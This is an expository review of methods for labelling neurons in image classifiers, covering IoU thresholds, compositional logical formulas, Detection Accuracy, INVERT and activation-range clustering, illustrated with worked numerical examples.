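A real broader term adds related images, not random ones. In this example, sports grounds other than tennis courts have a hit rate of 9.2%, compared with 0.5% for the whole dataset, probably because they look similar to tennis courts. IoU passes the sanity tests of Oikarinen and colleagues, but those tests start from a unit's correct or best label. A correct label often has a high IoU, which raises the required hit rate. When the starting label is poor, a related but much too broad term can easily meet the requirement.

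### The dispute over the 0.04 bar

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, argues that Network Dissection's results are weaker than they look. He calls the IoU threshold of 0.04 surprisingly low and notes that Bau and colleagues set it "without further explication". Even the best examples they show reach an IoU of only about 0.3. In ResNet, which had the most detectors, only a small fraction of units pass the threshold, and only about a quarter of Broden's concepts match any unit. He concludes that there is little evidence that single units represent human concepts.

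Bau and colleagues had partly answered this in the 2017 paper. They wrote that their qualitative results don't depend on the threshold, because changing it changes the number of detectors in every network but leaves the ranking of the networks stable. *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models* (2021) gives the same justification for using 0.04 on chest X-ray networks. This is a good defence for comparing networks, but Freiesleben's criticism holds when the aim is to check whether a particular unit's label is right.

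Still, an IoU of 0.04 is well above chance. A label unrelated to the unit has an expected IoU of at most 0.005 at this cut, however large the label is. A score eight times as high is evidence of some connection but not of a good description, because a label the same size as the active set reaches 0.04 with coverage and precision of only 7.7%. By the same calculation, an IoU of 0.30 corresponds to coverage and precision of 46%, so Freiesleben's statement that regions and activations "match only to 30%" makes the best units sound somewhat worse than they are.

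The size limit may also partly explain why he found that so few concepts match a unit. Broden includes concepts that appear in as few as ten images. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives counts that total about 30,000 images for the two collections that supply Broden's objects. If an object appears in ten of these images and fills a tenth of each, it covers about 0.003% of the pixels. Its IoU with a unit active on 0.5% of the pixels can't exceed 0.007, so even a unit that responded to every instance of the object would not count as a detector.

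A unit with a low IoU can also be useful for recognising whole images. In 2020, Bau and colleagues found a unit whose IoU with "airplane" was 9.0%. A single threshold on its peak activation separated ImageNet's two airplane classes from the other 998 with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on airplanes and the accuracy on everything else, so 50% is expected by chance. The IoU understates how much information the unit carries about airplanes, perhaps because an enlarged activation map is too coarse to follow an airplane's outline.

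Balanced accuracy alone can't rule out that "airplane" is much too specific a label. Suppose the threshold is equally accurate on airplanes and on other pictures. In 10,000 pictures spread evenly over the 1,000 classes, about 17 of the 20 airplanes would exceed it, and so would about 1,440 of the other pictures. "Airplane" would then describe only about 1% of the pictures above the threshold. The true figure depends on how the errors divide between the two groups.

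### When the right word is missing

If the concept a unit responds to is not on the list of labels, the highest-scoring label will often be too broad or too narrow, and IoU determines which. Suppose the missing concept would match the active set perfectly. A narrower label that covers half of the active set and nothing else has an IoU of 0.5. So does a broader label that covers the whole active set and is twice its size. Of these labels, the tool picks the one closest in size to the active set, measured as a ratio. For example, a unit for sports grounds would be labeled "tennis court" if tennis courts made up a third of its active set and the only broader label were four times the size of the active set.

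Zhou and colleagues give examples of gaps in Broden's labels. Broden has no entry for "the corner of a room". It has "chair", but a unit that detects the legs of wooden stools would have a low IoU with that label, because the legs are a small part of what people mark as chairs. Such a unit might get no label, although its function is quite clear.

The gaps are worst for simple visual patterns. Bau and colleagues had raters look at 15 strongly activating images per unit and judge whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of Network Dissection's labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. Bau and colleagues attribute the low figure to Broden, whose colours and textures supplied good descriptions for only a minority of these units. Zhou and colleagues report that even in the last layer, raters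 accepted only 39% of Network Dissection's labels for texture units, compared with 96% of the human labels.

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the effect of the annotations by labelling 123 units of one scene classifier twice, first with ADE20k and then with Pascal, two of the collections in Broden. Sixty of the units got very different labels. Some of the milder differences were in breadth. Units 9 and 181 were both labelled "plant" with ADE20k, at IoUs of 0.082 and 0.068. With Pascal, both became "potted plant", and their IoUs rose to 0.194 and 0.140.

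The scores for "potted plant" are about twice as high as those for "plant", but this doesn't show that it is the better label. The two collections contain different images, and a concept can score higher simply because its size is closer to that of the active set. "Potted plant" would be too narrow if the units also respond to trees and hedges, and "plant" would be too broad if they don't. Deciding between them would require scoring both labels on the same images.

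La Rosa and Gilpin replace the fixed list with a segmentation model that marks the location of any concept a user types in. They tested it on a network that identifies bird species, against a segmentation model limited to a fixed list of everyday concepts. For the highest activations, the fixed-list labels had an average coverage of 0.67 but a precision of only 0.03. They were words such as "bird" and "animal", which don't distinguish one bird species from another. The open list, which included species, colours and body parts, gave a coverage of 0.19 and a precision of 0.13. IoU was correctly higher for the open list, at 0.077 compared with 0.029. Without the open list for comparison, the low IoU would have been the only sign that the fixed-list labels were too generic.

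People were less sensitive to the difference. La Rosa and Gilpin asked 100 participants to rate, from 1 to 5, how many of the concepts in each label matched the level of detail in the images. The fixed list averaged 3.22 and the open one 3.27. The researchers suggest that non-experts find it hard to mark down a label like "bird" when the pictures show birds. But when participants rated how relevant the concepts were to the task, they gave the fixed list 2.59 and the open one 4.30.

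An open vocabulary also lets users add concepts they notice are missing. One unit seemed to respond to shops and shop windows, but the concept list came from ADE20k, which had neither. The unit's label therefore referred to trade names and brands, with an IoU of 0.093. When La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing concepts and ran the search again, the new label included them and had a higher IoU. Added concepts don't automatically appear in the label, because the search discards any concept that fails to improve the score.

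The segmentation model also makes errors, such as marking vertical tanks as arcade machines, and it can distinguish between concepts differently from human annotators. When La Rosa and Gilpin compared labels based on its masks with labels based on human annotations of the same images, only 56% of the concepts agreed for the highest activations. They traced some of the disagreement to differences in granularity, which affected 12% of all concepts. In one case, the human annotations led to "CD player" and the model's masks to "video player", although both probably referred to the same kind of device.

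## Longer logical formulas

When a list of annotated concepts lacks the right word, a tool can sometimes combine listed words into a substitute. Mu and Andreas's logical formulas, known as *compositional explanations*, are substitutes of this kind. A formula's length is the number of concepts in it, so "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" has length 3, and a Network Dissection label has length 1. A longer formula can be broader or narrower than the label it replaces, depending on its operators.

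### How the search builds a formula

Mu and Andreas labelled the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 that classifies scenes. Their vocabulary was 1,105 concepts (scenes, objects, parts and colours) annotated in a collection of scene photographs. As in Network Dissection, the active set was the top 0.5% of positions and the score was IoU.

No search can try every formula by brute force. With OR, AND and AND NOT as connectives, 1,105 concepts give about 12 billion formulas of length 3, and each further concept multiplies that number by more than 3,000. Mu and Andreas therefore use *beam search*, which extends only the most promising formulas:

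1. Score every single concept by its IoU with the unit and keep the best ten.
2. Join each of these ten to every concept in the vocabulary, using each connective in turn, and score the results.
3. Keep the ten best formulas found so far, and repeat step 2 until the formulas reach the maximum length.

The set of ten formulas is called the beam, and its width is ten. Short formulas can stay in the beam, so the search returns the best formula it found of any length up to the maximum.

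### What each operator does to breadth

Joining a concept to a label with OR adds pixels, so it never lowers coverage, while AND and AND NOT remove pixels, so they never raise it. Any of the three can raise or lower precision, depending on how often the unit is active on the pixels added or removed.

The numbers below are invented, for a unit that is active on 5,000 of a million pixels.

| Label | Pixels it fits | Active pixels among them | Coverage | Precision | IoU |
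| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| water | 12,000 | 1,300 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.083 |
| water OR river | 18,000 | 2,000 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.095 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 9,000 | 1,800 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.148 |

The final formula is three times as long as "water" but describes fewer pixels, so a formula's length doesn't reveal how broad it is.

What the logical operators can do depends on whether the dataset's annotations overlap. La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, distinguish pixels with one annotation from pixels with several. AND deletes every pixel with only one annotation, while AND NOT deletes only pixels with both concepts. If annotations never overlap, AND leaves nothing and AND NOT changes nothing, so only OR is useful and lengthening a formula can only broaden it. Broden labels pixels with colours as well as objects,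 so many of its annotations overlap and a longer formula can be narrower.

Most of Mu and Andreas's formulas are lists of alternatives. Of the first 30 units in their appendix, 26 have length-3 formulas that use only OR. Of those formulas, 23 include the unit's original one-word label, so they can't be narrower than that label.

### What Mu and Andreas found

The mean IoU rose from 0.059 at length 1 to 0.099 at length 10, an increase of 68%. Most of the gain comes by length 3. In *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023) ran the same search on the same kind of network and got 0.058 at length 1 and 0.085 at length 3, an increase about two-thirds as large as the one from length 1 to length 10.

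Unit 106, the sports-field unit with the one-word label "bullring", is the clearest success. Its length-10 formula lists eight sports settings and excludes football fields and railings. IoU rises from 0.05 at length 1 to 0.12 at length 3 and 0.17 at length 10. The longest formula is still far from an exact description, because an IoU of 0.17 means coverage and precision of only 29% when the label and the active set are the same size.

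Mu and Andreas also inspected 128 randomly chosen units along with their length-10 formulas. They judged that 88 (69%) had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that 40 (31%) responded to at least some unrelated things. They sorted the 88 into three kinds.

| Kind of formula | Units | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The concepts look alike and their names are related | 50 | several words for towers |
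| The concepts look alike but their names are unrelated | 28 | cradle OR autobus OR fire escape |
| A concept with exceptions | 10 | (water OR river) AND NOT blue |

In this sample, one-word labels seem to have been too specific much more often than too generic, since 78 units needed a wider label and 10 needed a narrower one. But the scoring rule also contributes to this pattern. At an IoU of 0.059, adding a concept raises the score if the unit is active on just 6% of the added pixels, so the search readily adds alternatives.

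The categories also depend on the researchers' interpretations of the images, some of which are loose. In the appendix, they summarise a unit with the formula "cockpit OR wave OR viaduct" as detecting "dome-like things", and one with "slum OR toilet OR pantry" as detecting debris. Both summaries are vague rather than general, under the distinction drawn earlier.

### How much of the gain is real

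The best attainable IoU can't fall as the maximum length grows, because every formula of length 3 is still available when the limit is 10. The best IoU found by beam search can't fall either, if the search keeps its best formulas from one step to the next. Mu and Andreas report that their increase is statistically significant (p = 2 × 10⁻⁹), but the test is not very informative because the score could not have fallen.

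Some of the gain probably comes from overfitting to this dataset. Suppose a rare object covers 200 pixels across the dataset. At an IoU of 0.059, adding it to the formula raises the score if at least 12 of those pixels are active. Activation maps are coarse grids that the tool enlarges, so a single active cell that overlaps the object can cover 12 of its pixels. With 1,105 concepts to try at every step, some will raise the score by chance. Choosing each formula on half of the images and scoring it on the other half would show how much of the gain carries over to new images.

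Later concepts can add very little to a label's IoU. Unit 0's length-3 label, "reception OR work surface OR bar", has an IoU of 0.106, and seven more concepts, including "ticket counter" and "NOT bottle", raise it to 0.107. A large increase doesn't show that a unit detects only one thing. Unit 16's IoU rises from 0.031 to 0.112, a larger relative increase than unit 106's, but Mu and Andreas classify the unit as a mixture of gyms, windmills and other things.

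Mu and Andreas also measured how accurately the network classifies scenes when a given unit is active. Accuracy was higher for units with a higher IoU, and this correlation grew stronger as formulas got longer, reaching 0.31 at length 10. This is evidence that the formulas capture something real, because the correlation should have weakened if the added concepts were only noise. A correlation of 0.31 is modest, though, and accounts for about a tenth of the variation in accuracy.

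Mu and Andreas also used formulas to predict the network's mistakes. One unit that contributes to the answer "swimming hole" responds to water that isn't blue. When they made the water in a picture blue, the prediction changed to "grotto", and the same happened in many of the other networks they tried. This supports the "NOT blue" part of the formula with evidence from outside the search. But they built such examples by hand for only a few units, so the examples don't show how often every part of a ten-part formula is correct.

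### Unique labels

Longer formulas also make labels more distinct. In Mu and Andreas's search, 42% of the labels assigned at length 1 belonged to only one unit. The share rose to 97% at length 3 and 100% at length 10.

The improvement is even larger if we count units instead of labels. At length 1, each label belongs to 2.61 units on average, so the 512 units share about 196 labels. If 42% of those labels are unique, only about 82 units, or 16%, have a label that no other unit has. "Pool table" belongs to 15 units and "house" to 12.

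Mu and Andreas conclude that the units are much more specialised than Network Dissection suggests. The figures are weak evidence for this. With billions of formulas available, two units that respond to nearly the same things will usually get different ones, because a small difference in their active pixels can change which formula fits best. At length 3, for example, three units have the label "sink OR toilet OR bathtub" and two others have "sink OR toilet OR countertop". These are counted as different labels, but all five units probably respond to bathroom fixtures.

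Units 3 and 17 are a similar case. Their length-10 formulas share five concepts: auditoriums, indoor cinemas, theatre stages, cinema screens and conference centres. Mu and Andreas summarise unit 3 as detecting screens and unit 17 as detecting flat areas, a difference that would be hard to guess from the formulas.

A label can be unique without being specific. For example, "sky OR building" and "sky OR road" are different formulas, but each fits a large share of outdoor photographs.

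### Lists in place of a missing word

The formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" combines seemingly unrelated objects. Mu and Andreas think the unit detects vertical rails, which Broden doesn't annotate. If they are right, the formula is too specific because it misses rails on other objects, and too generic because it includes the parts of a bus that have no rails.

In one experiment that fits this reading, they pasted a cradle into a picture of a street, and the network's answer changed to "fire escape". A cradle has little in common with a fire escape apart from its bars. The change was not very reliable when they varied the cradle's size and position.

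A reader can't tell from the formula alone whether a unit responds to one shared property or to several unrelated things. "Courthouse OR throne room OR ballroom" sounds more coherent than the rails formula, but Mu and Andreas count that unit as mixed because it seems to respond to columns and to chandeliers. The split between 69% meaningful and 31% mixed units therefore depends on whether someone looking at the images thinks of a shared property.

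Broader words in the vocabulary can replace some lists. La Rosa and Gilpin describe an earlier method that uses an ontology, a hierarchy of concepts, to infer that every annotated cat is also an animal. This would help with unit 106, whose concepts are nearly all kinds of sports ground, but not with the rails unit, because no ordinary hierarchy puts cradles and buses under "things with vertical rails". With the open vocabulary that La Rosa and Gilpin propose, a user who suspects rails can add that phrase and run the search again.

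### Detection Accuracy

Because the search maximises IoU, judging its results by IoU will nearly always favour longer formulas. Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, propose a separate measure:

$$\text{Detection Accuracy} = \frac{\text{images in which the unit's active pixels overlap the label}}{\text{images in which the label appears}}.$$

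This is a form of precision that counts images instead of pixels. It ignores how much of the labelled region the unit covers, as long as there is some overlap.

Makinwa and colleagues compared one-concept labels with length-3 formulas in four networks. The formula had the higher IoU for at least 99.8% of units in each network, but the results were much closer when measured by Detection Accuracy.

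| Network | One concept scores higher | Length-3 formula scores higher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 56% | 43% |
| AlexNet | 38% | 61% |
| ResNet-50 | 54% | 45% |
| DenseNet-161 | 56% | 43% |

In ResNet-18, average Detection Accuracy generally fell as formula length increased to 10, while average IoU rose. Makinwa and colleagues interpret the drop in accuracy as a penalty for wordiness, though it is more precisely a penalty for breadth. Suppose "bullring" appears in 10 images and the unit detects it in 8, while "pitch" appears in 40 other images and the unit detects it in 20. The scores are 0.80 and 0.50, and "bullring OR pitch" scores 28/50, or 0.56. When concepts appear in different images, a list joined by OR cannot score higher than its best member, even if the unit responds to all of them.

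Like any form of precision, the measure also doesn't account for coverage. The table is good evidence that the preference for long formulas comes largely from IoU, but it doesn't show that the short labels have the right breadth.

Makinwa and colleagues also tried using Detection Accuracy within the search, to choose each unit's label from the beam. With this method, 438 of ResNet-18's 512 units were labeled with a single concept. The scores of these labels were also less closely related to the network's accuracy than those of ordinary length-3 formulas, and the researchers advise against using the measure this way.

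The researchers had more success when the search still ranked formulas by IoU but stopped once a longer formula no longer improved Detection Accuracy. Under this rule, 245 units kept a single concept. For 179 of these, the researchers judged that the one word already expressed the general idea that the longer formula described in more detail.

The numerical support for the stopping rule is partly circular, because it relies on Detection Accuracy, which was also used in choosing the new labels. The support comes from correlating a label's score with the network's accuracy on images that both activate the unit and fit the label. With Detection Accuracy as the score, the correlation rose from 0.49 for ordinary length-3 formulas to 0.53 with the stopping rule. With IoU as the score, it fell from 0.12 to −0.05.

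### INVERT and the minimum size of a label

Bykov and colleagues replace IoU in the search itself. Their method, INVERT, needs only a list of the concepts in each image, not their outlines, and it uses no activation threshold. It scores a label $L$ by how well the activation $f$ separates images that fit the label from images that don't:

$$\text{AUC}(f, L) = \frac{\text{number of pairs } x \notin L,\ y \in L \text{ with } f(x) < f(y)}{|\{x \notin L\}| \cdot |\{y \in L\}|}.$$

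AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random image that fits the label activates the unit more than a random image that doesn't. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Overly specific labels can still have a high AUC. Suppose a unit's 100 highest activations in a set of 10,000 photographs are the set's 100 dogs, ten of which are poodles. "Dog" has an AUC of 1. "Poodle" misses 90 of the dogs, but its AUC is at least 0.991 because those 90 are few among the 9,990 photographs without poodles. If "animal" fits 1,000 photographs, and the unit responds to the other 900 animals no more than to photographs without animals, the AUC of "animal" is only about 0.55.

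The length-2 formulas that Bykov and colleagues found by maximising AUC in the last layer of ResNet-18 reflect this preference, with an average AUC of 0.997 but an IoU of only 0.002. Many of them probably used AND, which can shrink a label to a few strongly activating images. When formulas were chosen by IoU instead, their IoU rose between length 1 and length 3, while their AUC fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.82. The fall doesn't prove that the added concepts were wrong, because AUC tends to drop when a label grows to include images that activate the unit less strongly.

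To counter the bias, INVERT lets the user set a minimum, α, and a maximum, β, for the share of the dataset that a label may fit. The maximum can be at most 0.5. The user also sets the formula's length in advance. Bykov and colleagues tested these settings on 50 units from each of four image classifiers, using 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes makes up 0.1% of the photographs, and the researchers added 473 broader terms from WordNet to these classes.

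Without a minimum, the label with the highest AUC was typically a single class. A minimum of 0.2% rules out all single-class labels, so the search has to use a broader term or a combination. With such a minimum, longer formulas improved AUC, but the scores stayed lower than those of the narrow labels. The researchers give unit 88 of a ResNet-18 as an example.

| Minimum share of images | Formula | Actual share | AUC |
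| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck | 0.3% | 0.960 |
| 0.5% | (recreational vehicle OR truck) AND NOT pickup | 0.7% | 0.923 |
| 1% | (public transport OR motor vehicle) AND NOT car | 1.6% | 0.823 |

All three formulas have the same length, but the last fits about five times as many images as the first because the minimum determines how broad the label is. AUC can't show which of the three is best, because the narrowest would score highest even if the unit responded to a much wider range of vehicles. The breadth therefore depends on the person who sets the minimum rather than on the scoring rule.

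INVERT can also do well without long formulas. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) limited INVERT to one concept per unit and tested the labels on generated images. INVERT had or tied for the highest average AUC in five of six networks. Kopf and colleagues note that it may have had an advantage because it optimises the same metric.

### How often beam search misses the best formula

Beam search can miss the best formula because it never revises its early choices. If two concepts score poorly alone but well together, both may be left out of the beam, so the search will not try the combination. Until recently nobody knew how often this happened, because finding the true optimum seemed infeasible.

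La Rosa and Gilpin's 2026 method finds the formula with the highest IoU among those with up to three concepts. For every partial formula, it calculates an upper limit on the IoU of any extension, using the largest number of active pixels and the smallest number of inactive pixels that the extension could include. It discards the partial formula if this limit is below a score that another formula is certain to reach. On Broden, the method calculated more than 100 million of these limits per ResNet-18 unit, but the exact IoU of only 47 formulas on average. This took about 96 minutes per unit, roughly the same as an ordinary beam search.

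A beam search of width 5 returned a different formula from the optimal search for 9% of units in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet-161. The loss in score was small. Among the ResNet-18 units where the two formulas differed, the average IoU was 0.073 for beam search and 0.077 for the optimal search. Better searching alone therefore won't bring these labels close to a perfect match.

The formulas that beam search misses affect a label's breadth more than one would expect from the scores, because many of them contain AND or AND NOT. Beam search is more likely to miss a formula that narrows a concept than one that only joins concepts with OR. In one case it returned "(table OR sink) AND white", with an IoU of 0.036, while the optimum was "(white AND table) OR sink", with 0.040. Both formulas use the same concepts, but the first wrongly excludes sinks that aren't white.

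The two searches sometimes find labels with equal IoU but different meanings. Beam search labelled one unit "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which implies that a ball pit in a dining room would not activate it. The dataset contains no such picture, so that implication is unsupported. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which applies the exception only to flowers, and the dataset does contain pictures of flowers in dining rooms.

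### Why formulas stay short

Recent work usually limits formulas to about three concepts, partly because finding a guaranteed optimum takes so much computation. The number of possible formulas grows exponentially with length, and with no limit on length, the upper bounds on IoU would approach 1, so the search could rule out almost no formulas.

La Rosa and Gilpin keep formulas short mainly because long ones don't help people understand a unit. Computing time doesn't explain the limit, since their faster version of beam search took 0.19 minutes per unit for length 3 and 0.42 minutes for length 20, on a dataset with 847 non-overlapping concepts.

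The limit on formula length can make a label too specific when the vocabulary lacks a general word. The three-concept label for unit 106 is "bullring OR pitch OR volleyball court", which still leaves out tennis courts and baseball fields.

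## How the activation threshold changes the right breadth

The formulas for unit 106 describe only the top 0.5% of its activations, because Mu and Andreas kept Network Dissection's threshold. A lower threshold enlarges the active set, so the same label can go from too generic to too specific for the same unit.

### One unit at three thresholds

Suppose a unit responds to 10,000 photographs as follows.

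| Photographs | Number | Activation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| poodles | 50 | 9 |
| other dogs | 250 | 5 |
| other animals | 1,200 | 2 |
| everything else | 8,500 | 0 |

The label with the highest IoU then depends on the threshold.

| Threshold | Active photographs | IoU of "poodle" | IoU of "dog" | IoU of "animal" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 50 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 300 | 0.17 | 1 | 0.20 |
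| 1 | 1,500 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 1 |

The label "dog" is too generic at a threshold of 8, where it has perfect coverage but a precision of only 0.17, and too specific at a threshold of 1, where it has perfect precision but a coverage of 0.20. For activations between 4 and 8, the unit responds only to dogs that aren't poodles, so the correct label is "dog AND NOT poodle".

The size limit on IoU would tend to make real tools produce broader labels at lower thresholds, even for a unit without such levels. A concept that covers half of all pixels can score at most 0.01 when 0.5% of pixels are active, and at most 0.40 when 20% are active.

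La Rosa (2024), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods*, varied the threshold from the top 0.5% to the top 50% of activations for 100 units of a ResNet-18. As the range widened, more labels were colours and fewer were scenes. When the range started from the weakest activations instead, widening it reduced the number of object labels.

*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, by La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), argues that size can't explain these shifts, for two reasons. The first is that colours and objects have similar average areas but respond to the threshold in opposite ways. This reason is weak because eleven colour names cover every pixel, while hundreds of object names share the pixels, so a typical colour covers far more of the dataset. The second, better reason is that the strongest and weakest activations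 get different kinds of labels even when both ranges contain the same number of pixels.

### Effects below the usual threshold

Labelling only the strongest activations would do little harm if the weaker ones had no effect on the network. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, tested whether they do by setting each channel of a ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time. They measured the change in accuracy and loss on each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and summed the absolute changes.

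| Most strongly activating images | Average share of a channel's total effect |
| --- | --- |
| top 15 | 0.26% |
| top 100 | 1.5% |
| top 10% | 31% |
| top 50% | 77% |

Each of the top 15 images has about nine times the average effect, but 15 images are too few to account for much of the total. MILAN bases its labels on 15 images, so a MILAN label could describe those images perfectly and still leave out more than 99% of what the channel does.

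Weaker activations can also reveal errors that the strongest ones don't show. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan, 2024) studied the output units of classifiers. Images with moderate activations could include mislabelled pictures and counterexamples to a spurious pattern, such as class members without the usual background. The researchers used these images to find and reduce spurious patterns the models had learned.

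### A formula for each range

La Rosa and colleagues' method, Clustered Compositional Explanations, gives each unit several labels. It collects the unit's non-zero activations across the dataset and splits them into five ranges with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby numbers. For each range, it counts only pixels with activations in that range as active and searches for the formula of up to three concepts whose IoU with those pixels is highest.

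The researchers chose k-means over fixed percentiles because a percentile boundary could split the activations for one concept, such as "car", between two ranges. They settled on five ranges because adding more produced mostly repeated labels, with fewer than about 30% new.

Five searches per unit would be slow with Mu and Andreas's beam search, which calculated the exact IoU of nearly 40,000 formulas per unit on average. La Rosa and colleagues first calculate an optimistic estimate of each formula's IoU. For "cat OR dog", the estimate assumes that the active pixels on cats and on dogs don't overlap, which makes the intersection as large as possible. It also assumes the two concepts overlap as much as the boxes around them allow, which makes the area covered by the label as small as possible. The true IoU can't exceed this estimate, so the search can skip any formula whose estimate is too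 low to enter the beam. This reduced the exact calculations to 129 per unit and the time from more than an hour to less than two minutes.

Besides IoU, they measure coverage and precision, both by pixels and by images. They also use *label masking*, which hides everything in an image except the regions the label describes, then checks how similar the unit's activations remain. This is closer to an experiment than the overlap measures, but it favours broad labels because they leave more of the image visible.

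### Default labels for weak activations

For a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, the five ranges gave these average results.

| Range | IoU | Coverage | Precision | Units with a default label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0% |

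The labels for the weakest range have the highest IoU but are the least informative. Most are lists of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey", or colours mixed with a general concept such as "sky", and the same few recur across units. When La Rosa and colleagues ran the method on untrained networks, every range received labels of this kind. They therefore treat these as default labels, which the search returns when activations are effectively random, and call the ranges that receive them *unspecialised*. Such a label is not evidence that the unit detects the colours listed.

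IoU produces such labels because, when activations are random, the label that covers the most pixels scores highest. Suppose a range includes a third of all pixels, scattered at random. A label that fits 10% of the pixels has an expected IoU of about 0.08, and one that fits 50% has about 0.25. The search therefore joins the most common concepts with OR. This also inflates the method's average IoU over the five ranges, which is 0.15. Ordinary length-3 formulas average 0.08, and the strongest range alone scores 0.09.

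Default labels occur at activations near zero, which are not always the lowest. In a DenseNet layer without ReLU, activations can be negative, so those near zero fall in the middle range. In that range, 95% of the units had default labels, compared with 5% in each of the most negative and most positive ranges. Strongly negative activations can therefore have specific labels too, and a tool that uses only the highest-activating images would miss them.

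An unspecialised range can still affect the network's output. Masking the activations in one range at a time changed the ResNet-18's prediction in 9.7% of cases for the weakest range and in 11.6% to 13.8% for the others.

### Whether labels narrow as activation rises

La Rosa and colleagues report that in layers with ReLU, weaker activations tend to match general concepts such as "building" or "sky", and stronger ones match more complex objects. They call this *progressive specialisation*. Unit 455, for example, responds to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rises.

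They also find that the weaker activations often surround the object that the stronger ones pick out. This pattern may partly come from enlarging the activation maps. If the tool interpolates between the cells of a coarse grid, every strong response gets a border of intermediate values. A unit that responds only to lamps would then seem to respond weakly to the wall behind them. Changing the label from "lamp" to "wall" would shift it to the surroundings, not broaden it as a change from "poodle" to "dog" would.

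A progression like "animal", "dog", "poodle" is probably uncommon. The researchers inspected 128 units and judged that only about 15% had related labels across all their activation ranges. The rest responded to unrelated things at different activation levels. For example, unit 368 responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks. The researchers warn that these judgements are subjective.

Oikarinen and Weng give an example of each kind from a ResNet-50. Neuron 140 responds mostly to birds, with different types of bird at different activation levels. Neuron 136 responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals. No single word, broad or narrow, would describe neuron 136 well.

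### Vocabularies at several levels

The best label for a range may be missing from the annotations, especially if it is a narrow term. The open-vocabulary version by La Rosa and Gilpin replaces the annotations with a segmentation model and lets users add such terms. Users can also divide the concepts into sets and search one set at a time or all of them together.

Concepts like "animal" and "cat" need separate sets because the segmentation model assigns each pixel exactly one concept from a set. If both were in the same set, the model would label every cat as one or the other, depending on its training data. With two sets, the same pixels can count as both, and IoU then determines which word fits the unit better.

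To label neurons in a classifier of bird species, La Rosa and Gilpin used three levels of bird concepts, plus everyday concepts for the background. The first level covered species, body shapes and colours, the second covered body parts, and the third covered details such as "blue bird's wing". For neuron 19's second-strongest activation range, searching only the first level found species and coloured birds, while searching only body parts found the specific parts to which the neuron responds. Searching all the levels together gave the highest score, but a formula can hold only three concepts, so it can leave out parts that a separate search would find.

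La Rosa and Gilpin's comparison of this open list with everyday words, described earlier for the strongest activations only, also shows how the right breadth changes with activation. The last two columns below show average coverage divided by average precision, which is roughly how many times larger the label is than the active set.

| Range | IoU, everyday words | IoU, open list | Relative size, everyday words | Relative size, open list |
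| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (weakest) | 0.388 | 0.357 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.170 | 0.173 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 0.142 | 0.147 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 0.091 | 0.113 | 5.7 | 2.4 |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.029 | 0.077 | 20 | 1.4 |

Everyday words do about as well as the specialist list in the lower three activation ranges. In the strongest range, labels such as "bird" cover about 20 times as many pixels as are active. A researcher who tested everyday words only on mid-range activations would see no need for species names.

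Using a segmentation model instead of human annotations doesn't seem to lower the scores. On the scene classifier, where human annotations were available, the average IoU in the strongest range was 0.079 with the model's masks and 0.070 with human ones, and in the weakest range it was 0.212 and 0.219. These differences are small compared with the variation between units. Each method was also scored on its own masks, so a higher IoU doesn't prove that a label is better. The two methods agreed on 86% of concepts in the weakest range and 91% in the next, but many labels in those ranges are defaults, so the lower agreement for strong activations is more informative.

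### A weighted sum instead of ranges

Oikarinen and Weng avoid thresholds altogether. Their method, Linear Explanations, describes a unit by a list of concepts with weights and predicts its activation on an image $x$ as

$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i \, P(c_i \mid x),$$

where $P(c_i \mid x)$ is the probability that concept $c_i$ appears in the image. These probabilities come from human annotations or from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP.

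The hypothetical unit from the start of this discussion can be described exactly in this way, as 2 × animal + 3 × dog + 4 × poodle. A poodle is also a dog and an animal, so its predicted activation is 9. Other dogs get 5 and other animals get 2. This single formula therefore gives the correct label at every threshold.

The method finds the weights by fitting a linear model to the unit's activations on all training images, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. It then builds a shorter list from the concepts with the highest weights, adding one at a time. It stops at ten concepts, or when no addition raises the correlation between predicted and true activations by at least 0.02.

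This stopping rule can exclude narrow concepts. In the example, "animal" and "dog" together give a correlation of 0.975, and adding "poodle" raises it to 1, which is just enough improvement for the method to include the word. If only 20 of the 300 dogs were poodles, the correlation without "poodle" would already be 0.987. The method would then leave the word out, and the description would be too generic for the unit's strongest activations. Lowering the required improvement would keep the word but make descriptions longer.

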